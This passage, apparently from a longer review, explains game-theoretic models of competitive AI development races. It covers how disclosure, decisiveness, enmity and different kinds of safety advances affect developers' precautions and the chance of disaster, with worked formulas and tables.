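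The hazard also comes only from knowledge of how close developers are to winning, and a developer can publish a safety method without revealing that. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness and judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good for both present and future generations.

A more serious challenge comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the 2013 model, the highest score wins for certain, so two developers that know they are equal can each win outright by being very slightly less careful than the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a new technology, where luck plays a part. They keep the scores, the precautions and the enmity for two developers, but the one with the higher score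 now wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

Disclosure can then reduce competition, if developers learn that they are far apart, or lead them to cut precautions to get ahead, if they learn that they are close. Decisiveness (m) determines how bad the second outcome is. For two developers that know they are equal, cutting precautions (s) by a small ε raises the chance of winning by εm/4. Each extra win is worth se, where e is enmity, and the expected loss is ε/2. They therefore stop cutting when s falls to 2/(me), and if m is 2 or less they never start, however great their enmity. In the 2013 model, they would cut precautions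 to zero.

Solving the model at full enmity, with capabilities public, gives these chances of disaster:

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 | No luck (2013 model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% | 0% |

A little luck can also make a race more dangerous. When the gap is 0.5 and m is 10, the weaker developer takes almost no precautions (s = 0.13) and still wins one race in five. In the 2013 model it would never win, so its carelessness would do no harm.

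Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public and private information across all possible gaps. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and private information is safer above that. As decisiveness falls, a leader that can see a close rival quickly becomes more careful, because cutting corners no longer gains it much, while a developer that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly. Private information also has little or no advantage at the other extreme, where the 2013 formulas put the risk at 49% under both kinds of information for these values of µ and enmity. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

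*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a compatible result in a model where two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. With more uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, pausing is in a state's own interest in more cases. But when the states are nearly level, racing still tends to be the only stable outcome unless they place a very high weight on avoiding a catastrophe.

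In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that real AI companies had already acted contrary to the 2013 prediction, since the leading ones regularly published their capabilities results and still invested in safety. This is only weak evidence for low decisiveness, because the companies may have had little enmity at the time or thought the prize was still far off.

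Their historical cases are suggestive, but each has another explanation. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States put far more money into building a bomb and became less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute these changes to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war, which raised enmity.

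Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of harm from secrecy. The Soviet leadership exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead.

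Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, while secrecy may be safer near the end. Following this advice would require knowing how decisive the race is, meaning how little luck affects who wins. In their model, all developers know this value, m, and agree on it. In reality, a developer that thinks luck matters a lot may still cut corners if it believes its rival disagrees. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could by itself make a race more dangerous.

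### One race, one winner, one choice

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing developer may also test dangerous systems along the way, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average of both developers' precautions. With no information, two developers, µ = 2, full enmity and no luck, the chance of disaster is zero if only the winner's precautions count. If both developers' precautions count equally, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Precautions still slow a developer down as much as before, but they have only half as much influence on whether its own victory is safe. Weak developers gain a reason to be careful, since their choices matter even when they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduced influence has a stronger effect.

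The model also has only one prize, which arrives all at once, so developers earn nothing from the weaker systems they build along the way. A disaster is never worse for them than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* removes this limit on how bad a disaster can be. If a catastrophe can do a state more harm than winning would do it good, then in some cases both states would rather pause together than race, and each races only if it expects the other to.

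Every developer also makes only one choice. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, but the model contains only the end point. Real competitors can watch each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The greater risk-taking by those behind fits the 2013 model, in which weaker developers take fewer precautions, but modelling responses to an opponent's previous choice requires a race with more than one move.

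Adding time to the model can reverse its conclusions. In the 2013 model with public information, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford and colleagues' dynamic race, a bigger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Secrecy also looks worse in a dynamic model. Fudenberg and Koh find that developers have more trouble keeping each other to a safe pace when they can hide their progress, because a developer that abandons that pace can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

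Finally, developers in the 2013 model learn nothing about safety. They all know from the start that precautions of 0.8 mean a 20% chance of disaster, and no research changes that figure. They have no budget to divide between safety and speed, and they cannot discover that a system is more dangerous than they thought. Because s is both the effort a developer makes and the safety it gets, the model cannot represent a method that makes the same precautions work better.

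## When does a safety breakthrough make competing developers take more risk?

Two small extensions let the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues represent safety progress, and they give opposite results. Neither is in the original paper, but the paper's reasoning applies to both.

### Cheaper precautions

If a safety advance reduces how much precautions slow a developer down, the developer's score becomes c − ts, where t is the speed lost by taking full precautions. In the original model, t is 1.

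Dividing every score by t does not change who wins, and it turns the score into c/t − s. This is the score in the original race, but with capabilities running from 0 to µ/t instead of 0 to µ. Halving t has the same effect as doubling µ, so precautions that lower a developer's score less always make the race safer, unless it was already free of risk. With two developers, no information, full enmity and µ = 1, halving t from 1 to 1/2 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

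Developers respond to the breakthrough by raising their safety level s rather than keeping it the same and going faster, because lowering s by 0.01 now gains only half as much speed as before but adds just as much risk. With no information, the equilibrium becomes s = µ/(etn), so each developer gives up the same amount of speed as before, ts = µ/(en), and gets more safety.

This result depends on capability being fixed. A developer in the 2013 model cannot use the speed it saves to build a more powerful and more dangerous AI.

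### A lower hazard

A safety advance could make careless work less dangerous without changing how much precautions slow developers down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability d(1 − s). The 2013 model has d = 1, and safety research lowers d.

When two developers know nothing about capability, and µ and enmity are both 1, an advance that cuts d from 1 to 0.8 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60%. Before the advance, each developer chooses s = 0.5. If both kept s at 0.5 afterwards, the chance of disaster would fall to 40%, but each now benefits from lowering it. A developer that lowers s by 0.01 wins one more race in a hundred, and a win is now worth 0.6 on average instead of 0.5, so it gains 0.006. It loses 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.004, from the added risk in the half of races that it would have won anyway. Before the advance, the gain and the loss were both 0.005. Because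 the advance makes winning more valuable and lowering s less dangerous, both developers lower s to 0.25, where the gain and the loss are both 0.004.

In general, the gain per unit of precaution is the chance of survival times e/µ, and the cost is d/n. Setting them equal gives

chance of survival = dµ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. A lower hazard therefore reduces the chance of survival in the same proportion. This continues until the developers have no precautions left to cut, which happens at

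d = 1/(1 + µ/(en)).

Below that point, the chance of survival is simply 1 − d, and every further reduction in the hazard makes the race safer. The example with two developers runs as follows:

| Hazard, d | Precautions, s | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if s had stayed at 0.5 | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
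| 0.67 | 0 | 67% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25% | 13% | 0.38 |

The developers become worse off as the risk rises. This cannot happen to the well-informed lone developer in *Notes on risk compensation*, which takes more risk only when it prefers the result. Here, each developer would be better off if both had kept s at 0.5. At d = 0.67, each would then get a payoff of 0.33, twice what it actually gets. But either one would gain by cutting its precautions if the other kept s at 0.5.

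The more careful the developers were at the start, the further the hazard must fall before the race is safer than it was then. If their initial precautions were s₀ = µ/(en), the starting risk is 1 − s₀. Once they have abandoned all precautions, the risk equals the hazard, d, so the hazard has to fall by the fraction s₀ to bring the risk back to its starting level. With two developers, that is a fall of 50%. With five developers and the same µ and enmity, s₀ is 0.2, so the risk starts at 80%, peaks at 83%, and drops below 80% once the hazard has fallen by more than 20%. The race with more developers is more dangerous to begin with, but a moderate safety advance is more likely to make it safer.

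A safety breakthrough can increase risk the most in a race that starts out safe. With two developers and µ = 2, both take full precautions at d = 1 and there is no risk. Any reduction in the hazard then creates some risk, which rises to 50% at d = 0.5 and returns to zero only if the hazard disappears. With a higher µ, the hazard can fall further before the developers cut precautions. At µ = 4, they keep full precautions until the hazard has halved, and the risk peaks at 33%.

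Real safety advances may lower both the hazard, d, and the handicap, t. As long as developers take some precautions but not full ones, the chance of survival is dµ/(ten), so a method that cuts d and t by the same proportion leaves the risk unchanged. If it cuts the handicap by more than the hazard, the race becomes safer. The worrying case is a method that makes careless systems much less dangerous without making careful work any faster.

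### When the runner-up can see the leader

If capabilities are public, the effect of a lower hazard d depends on enmity. At full enmity, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so the runner-up cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions (s = 0). A lower hazard doesn't change these precautions, so the risk falls in proportion to d. With two developers and µ = 1, the risk is 67% at d = 1, 53% at d = 0.8 and 33% at d = 0.5.

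With less enmity, the leader can be more careful than that, because the runner-up is reluctant to win recklessly. At an enmity of 0.5 and a hazard d of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can take precautions of up to 0.8 before the runner-up would gain by cutting its own to 0.4 to overtake. If d falls to 0.8, winning with precautions of 0.4 is worth 0.52 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.42. To stay ahead, the leader must then reduce its precautions to 0.55, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 36%.

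Averaged over all possible leads with µ = 1, the risk at this lower enmity rises from 42% to 45% when the hazard falls from 1 to 0.8, then drops to 33% when the hazard falls to 0.5. So the advance from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk in the hostile race but raises it in the friendlier one. The friendlier race is still safer at d = 0.8, but by a smaller margin.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption that capability is fixed. Developers in this model choose how well their systems perform, and better-performing systems are harder to make safe. The puzzle about the breakthrough that left AI systems as risky as before is based on this model.

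The maximum safety a developer can achieve falls as performance rises. A safety breakthrough makes this curve less steep, so a developer can have more safety at the same performance or more performance at the same safety. It makes little difference here whether precautions reduce performance less or the hazard itself is lower, since both shift the curve in the same way.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* divides the effect of a breakthrough into two movements. The first is straight up from the old curve to the new one, because the systems developers were already building become safer. The second is down along the new curve, as developers give up some of that safety for better performance to outcompete their rivals. If the second movement lowers safety as much as the first raised it, overall safety does not change.

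A small example, simpler than the web app's model, reproduces the puzzle. Two equal developers each choose a performance level, p. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability exp(−bp²), where b is the steepness of the tradeoff. Losing is worth nothing, as at full enmity. Suppose first that each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two races in three. Against an equal rival, raising p by 1% increases the chance of winning by 0.5% of its value, whatever the level of p, and reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by 2bp² percent of its value. These effects balance when bp² is one quarter, which makes the chance of avoiding disaster 78%. A lower b makes any given performance safer, but the developers then raise p until the chance of avoiding disaster is 78% again.

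Now change one thing. Let the chance of winning depend on the gap in performance instead of the ratio, using Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula with a decisiveness of 2. An extra unit of performance then wins as many additional races at a high level as at a low one. The developers choose p = 1/(2b), and performance grows so quickly as b falls that the risk rises. The table shows both cases, with 2 as the highest performance that anyone can reach:

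| Steepness, b | Performance (ratio decides) | Chance of avoiding disaster (ratio decides) | Performance (gap decides) | Chance of avoiding disaster (gap decides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 78% | 0.5 | 78% |
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 78% | 1 | 61% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 78% | 2 | 37% |
| 1/16 | 2 | 78% | 2 | 78% |
| 1/64 | 2 | 94% | 2 | 94% |

The limit at 2 acts as what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers at this boundary cannot respond to a safety gain by increasing performance, so they keep the whole gain. In the web app's plot, small safety insights do not raise total safety. It starts to rise only when the tradeoff is gentle enough for developers to reach the boundary. A ceiling on capability produces the same pattern for a lone developer.

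Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because these companies already operate at the boundary. If companies are somewhat careful and stay well below the boundary, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges a gap in the argument about careless companies, which is that a safety advance may also help researchers build stronger systems and so move the boundary outward. Careless companies would then offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than companies far from the boundary would.

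Modeling Cooperation describes the case where greater risk-taking more than offsets a safety improvement as an edge case. The improvement must apply at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical form must determine who wins. Both requirements are restrictive, and Modeling Cooperation considers the result highly unlikely in practice.

The table shows how much the second requirement can matter, since the risk rises in one contest and stays constant in the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues do use a contest decided by the gap, and Gan uses the same form with arrival dates in place of performance. The requirement that a safety method work at all levels of performance seems harder to meet, because methods often come from work on existing systems and may not work on much stronger ones. In the ratio contest, as for a lone developer, a method that halved the hazard only up to the current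 level of performance would keep its full benefit, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 78% to 88%.

Who receives the method also matters. The web app can show cases where improving only the leader's safety reduces the risk. In the ratio contest, if b falls from 1 to 1/8 for just one of the two developers, that developer raises its performance to twice its rival's and wins two races in three. Its systems are also safer than before, at 85%, because it no longer has to push as hard to stay competitive. The rival takes more risk, and its safety falls to 72%. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is 80%, but it returns to 78% if the rival gets the method too.

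In that example, performance is free apart from the danger. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an undated post about a related contest, assumes that developers pay for both safety and performance. Any developer can cause a disaster that makes everyone lose the prize. When safety spending becomes more productive in this model, developers choose more safety and more performance, so the added performance offsets only part of the safety gain.

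The post first treats safety and performance as independent, then adds a version where better performance makes safety harder. If doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster, the model initially gives each of two developers odds of 2 to 1. Tripling the productivity of safety spending would raise those odds to 6 to 1 if they kept dividing their money as before, but they shift money toward performance, so the odds rise only to 3 to 1. The chance that neither developer causes a disaster rises from 44% to 56%, rather than to 73%.

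### Deploy now or wait

Developers in the other models have to build something. In a preliminary draft from 2022, Stafford and colleagues add the option to wait until the technology is better understood. The developers in their model are rival states seeking a decisive military or political advantage from a risky technology, such as AI weapons.

Each developer has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, a developer can wait, deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. A developer at level 2 can therefore compete cautiously, but one at level 1 has only its most capable version, which is weak and dangerous. After each period, a developer below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A developer that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it with certain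 success and no danger.

Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail. If it fails, the race goes on. When both developers deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which goes first. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both developers −1. Since e is less than 1, a disaster is always worse than losing.

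In the numerical example plotted by Stafford and colleagues, a level-1 version fails half the time and a level-2 version fails 5% of the time. Deploying the cautious version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and each developer has a 25% chance of gaining a level in each period. Safety research lowers the remaining number, which is the risk that comes with a developer's most capable version.

Suppose enmity is 0.3 and a leader at level 2 faces a laggard at level 1. If the most capable versions carry a risk above about 20%, both developers wait. If the laggard then catches up, both deploy the cautious version. Overall, the chance that the race ends in disaster is 3.7%. If safety research lowers the risk of the most capable versions to between about 17% and 20%, two developers at level 2 would no longer settle for the cautious version. The leader expects this, so it deploys its cautious version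 immediately, hoping to win before the laggard catches up, and the chance of disaster rises to over 9%. If research lowers the risk of the most capable versions below about 17%, both developers deploy them immediately, and the chance of disaster jumps to 18%.

Solving the model with these numbers gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster. The last two columns are for developers that are both at level 2:

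| Risk of the most capable version | Leader and laggard, e = 0.3 | Tied, e = 0.3 | Tied, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 32% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 26% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% | 19% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The first proposition in the draft describes the pattern for tied developers, assuming that the level-1 version works moderately well and the cautious option is safe enough. Under these conditions, the risk of the most capable version has a threshold. Above the threshold, developers don't use that version, so making it safer has no effect on the overall risk. At the threshold, they start to use it, and the overall risk jumps. Each further improvement below the threshold reduces the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues prove this for a tie, and they find the same pattern in computations over a wide range of parameters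 when one developer is ahead.

These jumps are sudden partly because developers have so few versions to choose from. With many versions between the cautious one and the most capable one, developers could move up gradually, as they do on the tradeoff curve. Each step would still replace a safer version with a more dangerous one, so the direction of the effect would be the same.

Safety gains are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is higher. For tied developers in the example, the threshold is 21% at an enmity of 0.3 and 34% at 0.6. Reducing the risk of the most capable version from 30% to 18% therefore raises the overall risk from 8.7% to 19% in the friendlier race, because the developers start using that version. In the more hostile race they were already using it, so the overall risk falls from 32% to 19%. However, the more hostile race is at least as dangerous as the friendlier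 one in every row of the table, and Stafford and colleagues find that whenever enmity affects the risk, more enmity increases it.

Research that makes the cautious version safer can instead reduce the overall risk. When the tied developers have an enmity of 0.3 and the most capable version carries a 20% risk, just below the threshold, they deploy that version and the overall risk is 21%. If researchers then cut the risk of the cautious version from 5% to 2%, both developers prefer it, and the overall risk drops to 3.5%. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by improving a less potent version that states could substitute for a riskier one.

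Even this can raise the overall risk when developers would otherwise have deployed nothing. Tied developers both wait if the risk of the cautious version is at least half the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 version does not simply fail. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, that threshold is 7.5%. If the cautious version has a risk of 8% and the most capable one has a risk of 30%, both developers wait for mastery and there is no risk. If an advance lowers the cautious version's risk to 5%, they deploy it, and the overall risk rises to 8.7%.

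In a second proposition, the laggard deploys the dangerous level-1 version if enmity is high and that version has a decent chance of winning. Catching up would let the laggard achieve the same capability more safely, so a tie is less risky than a gap. If enmity is moderate or the level-1 version is too weak, the laggard waits and enters the contest only if it catches up. The proof assumes that the cautious version carries little risk, that the most capable one carries an intermediate risk, and that knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough.

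*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some experimental support for the idea that a developer who is behind takes more risk, although its participants were playing a simplified game. This means the same safety advance can affect the leader and the laggard differently. The leader may be able to use a cautious version of it, while the laggard must choose between waiting and taking the full risk.

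Stafford and colleagues have fully autonomous weapons in mind. They write that major military powers have refrained from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, such as civilian deaths or accidental escalation. Automated weapons may eventually make fewer errors than people do, but before then a partial advance in safety could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough to use while substantial risks remain. The draft therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they add up to a large reduction in risk. This advice depends on knowing that states are holding back because of the danger, not because the weapons are still ineffective or expensive. If danger is only a small part of the reason, a modest safety advance will barely change what they deploy.

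Stafford and colleagues tested several changes to their assumptions. The two propositions still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when more than two states compete. If some danger remains even at the highest level of knowledge, the overall risk still rises at first and later falls as the most capable version becomes safer.

When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so actual races could be riskier than the model predicts. The model could also overstate risk, because it assumes that each developer's choice depends only on the current levels of knowledge. A developer therefore cannot hold back on condition that its rival has held back so far, which rules out agreements that rivals might use to keep each other cautious after a safety advance.

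### Restraint that developers can give up

Competing developers, like a single developer, can offset a safety gain only by giving up restraint. A developer has no restraint to give up if it takes no precautions, has reached the performance boundary, or already deploys its most capable version, so a lower hazard can only make it safer.

The hostile race under public information is similar, even though the leader takes precautions. Those precautions depend on the size of its lead, and the runner-up is already willing to take any risk that would let it win.

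Restraint makes offsetting possible but does not determine its size. In the 2013 model, developers with plenty of restraint become more careful when precautions become easier. In Gan's illustrative model, three developers race through a dangerous period of AI progress with a 75% chance of disaster. If safety research became 25% more productive and they kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across productivity gains of 25% to 100%, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

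These developers have little room to speed up, since raising the share of computing power they use for research to its 95% limit would shorten the dangerous period only from 18 months to 14.6. Gan also considers a common rule under which the three developers are far more cautious, using 0.06% of their computing power for research and facing a 5.8% chance of disaster. The same 25% gain in the productivity of safety research raises the best common share to 0.22%, nearly four times as much, but the risk still falls to 4.9%. When the developers decide together, they speed up only if the benefit justifies the added risk to all three, not because they fear losing to one another.

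## If developers can slow down, does safety progress lead them to race or to hold back?

It depends on the kind of safety progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two developers can speed up or slow down at any time, a lower hazard favours racing, while faster safety research favours holding back. Unlike the states in Stafford and colleagues' model, each developer can hold back on condition that its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking developers would keep to a safe pace without government enforcement. The heads of several American AI companies called for such a pace in 2026.

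### Two developers and a safety threshold

At every moment, each developer chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is its speed added up over time. Development does not itself reduce a developer's payoff. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that is currently safe to have, rises at a steady speed, g, also between 0 and 1. The threshold could represent, for example, the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are.

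A disaster cannot happen while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both developers' profits. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is a constant, λ, and the chance of avoiding disaster for a time t above the threshold is e^(−λt). The danger comes from existing capability, so a developer that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

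A developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. The examples here use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With these numbers, the profits of two developers at full speed grow 2.7-fold per unit of time, as long as there is no disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, developers that are level go at full speed up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety arrives. If one developer is behind, it goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader chooses its most profitable response, which can be to slow down and let its rival draw level.

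### When danger holds developers back

Suppose the developers are level and exactly at the threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or 1/(2 + λ), because the hazard works like extra discounting. Racing is worth more when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. Racing adds 1 − g to both developers' speed, and each unit of shared progress raises profits at rate α − β. Below this cutoff (0.5 here), permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium. A developer that races gets at least the full value of racing whatever its rival does, so it would abandon the safe pace.

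Above the cutoff, both developers prefer pacing, but they may still race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses α in profit growth for each unit of speed it gives up, without the benefit of a slower rival. It would slow down alone only if λ were above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria between the two cutoffs, and pacing is the only equilibrium above the higher one.

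| Hazard, λ | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria | Chance of disaster in the first unit of time, if they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | pacing | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | both | 59% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | both | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | racing | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | racing | 10% |

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a leader that is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, with a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9. If the leader races, it gets 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it slows down until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if both then race and 0.370 if both then pace. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

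Developers could agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement, but this does not widen the range of hazards at which pacing can last. The threat works only when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same condition as before. More elaborate cooperation can even be more dangerous. If the developers are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than by pacing.

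### Lower hazard against faster safety research

Suppose the developers are pacing at a hazard of 0.9, so there is no risk. A safety advance then cuts the hazard to 0.4, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the developers race, the chance of disaster in the first unit of time rises from zero to 33%. If they keep racing, disaster is eventually certain, because the threshold never catches up with them. The hazard determines only how soon it comes, which at 0.4 is after 2.5 units of time on average. If the developers had already been racing at 0.9, the same advance would have reduced the risk in the first unit of time from 59% to 33%.

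This advance benefits the developers but harms people outside the race. Racing is now worth 0.42 to each developer, whereas pacing was worth 0.40. Below the lower cutoff, developers would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a lower hazard could make everyone in the race worse off.

Faster safety research has the opposite effect. With the hazard still at 0.4, raising g changes the outcome as follows:

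| Speed of safety, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.42 | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.42 | both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | pacing |

Lowering the hazard makes racing more attractive, because only developers that race face it. Faster safety research has the opposite effect, because it lets developers that pace grow faster without danger. When the hazard is constant, faster research does nothing for developers that race, because they are above the threshold either way.

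If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also helps racing developers, because that distance grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never reverses the result, as long as each step above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before. They also find that patience favours pacing in this case, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

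A real advance may both lower the hazard λ and raise g. With a constant hazard, pacing is an equilibrium when the ratio λ/(1 − g) is at least α − β, and racing is an equilibrium unless the ratio exceeds α. An advance that halves the hazard leaves the ratio unchanged if it also halves 1 − g, the gap between the speed of safety and full speed. In the example, cutting λ from 0.9 to 0.4 would not have ended pacing if the same research had raised g from 0.5 to 0.6.

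A breakthrough could also raise the threshold all at once. If the threshold jumps by 0.5 while the developers are pacing, they can go at full speed for one unit of time and then pace again. They use the whole increase to gain capability, and the risk stays at zero.

So the kind of progress that safety research brings would matter a great deal. Methods for containing systems that nobody knows how to make safe would mostly lower the hazard, while methods for making more capable systems reliably safe would raise the threshold. Many methods probably do some of each, and there is no way to measure the proportions within the model.

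### When safety is slow to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's model takes g as given. Developers can't spend money or computing power to raise it, and racing doesn't lower it by drawing researchers away from safety. The model also leaves out the possibility that more capable systems speed up safety research, which would give developers a reason to go faster.

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety research always ends racing as an equilibrium. But racing can persist however fast safety research advances if the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. With the same profit and discount rates, racing is then an equilibrium at every g below 1 if each unit of distance adds 4 or less to the hazard. If each unit adds less than 2, pacing is never an equilibrium. As safety comes closer to keeping up, the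 extra danger from racing shrinks, but so does the extra growth that developers would give up by pacing.

This second limit is less worrying than it sounds, because safety research still makes the race much safer even though it doesn't stop it. Suppose each unit of distance adds 1.5 to the hazard. The developers then have no pacing equilibrium at any g, but raising g from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the chance of disaster in the first unit of a race from 31% to 0.7%.

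A bigger problem is that the pacing strategy leads to pacing only if developers start close enough to the threshold. Developers that are level with each other but above the threshold lose growth by pausing, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Full-speed development would have raised their profits by 13% in that time. If they start too far above the threshold for safety to catch up that quickly, they race forever, even under the pacing strategy. Raising g to 0.9 lengthens the wait they will accept to 0.23 and more than triples the distance above the threshold at which they will still pause.

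### Hidden progress

In the basic model, each developer always sees how capable the other is. But AI companies have internal models they have not released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a new system becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a fixed lag. Any lead a developer builds in secret is then permanent, because its rival can go no faster than full speed.

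With a hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5, pacing is an equilibrium for detection lags of up to about 0.61 units of time. If safety research cuts the hazard to 0.6, pacing is still an equilibrium when progress is visible, but the maximum lag falls to 0.09. The reduction can therefore end pacing between rivals who hide their progress, even though pacing would continue if that progress were visible. Raising g to 0.7 would make pacing an equilibrium at any lag, because the hazard would then reach the upper cutoff, where a developer is willing to pace even if its rival races.

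Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, work inside the company. In their calculation, a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. If internal systems could also cause a disaster, a secret race would be dangerous from the start, so breaking the safe pace would be less profitable but more harmful to everyone else.

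### A race in which danger does not restrain

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes developers more inclined to hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can), how bad a disaster would be has no effect on when developers deploy.

Tan's two developers are states, and each decides when to deploy. The value of the technology, V, fluctuates over time. Deploying costs I, and the first deployment ends the game. The chance that the system is safe is

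q = 1 − e^(−ℓτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and ℓ is the safety learning rate. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes the whole prize, or nearly all of it. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D. The payoffs in the winner-takes-all case are:

- deploying first: qV − (1 − q)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever qV is greater than I, or equivalently, whenever V is greater than I/q.

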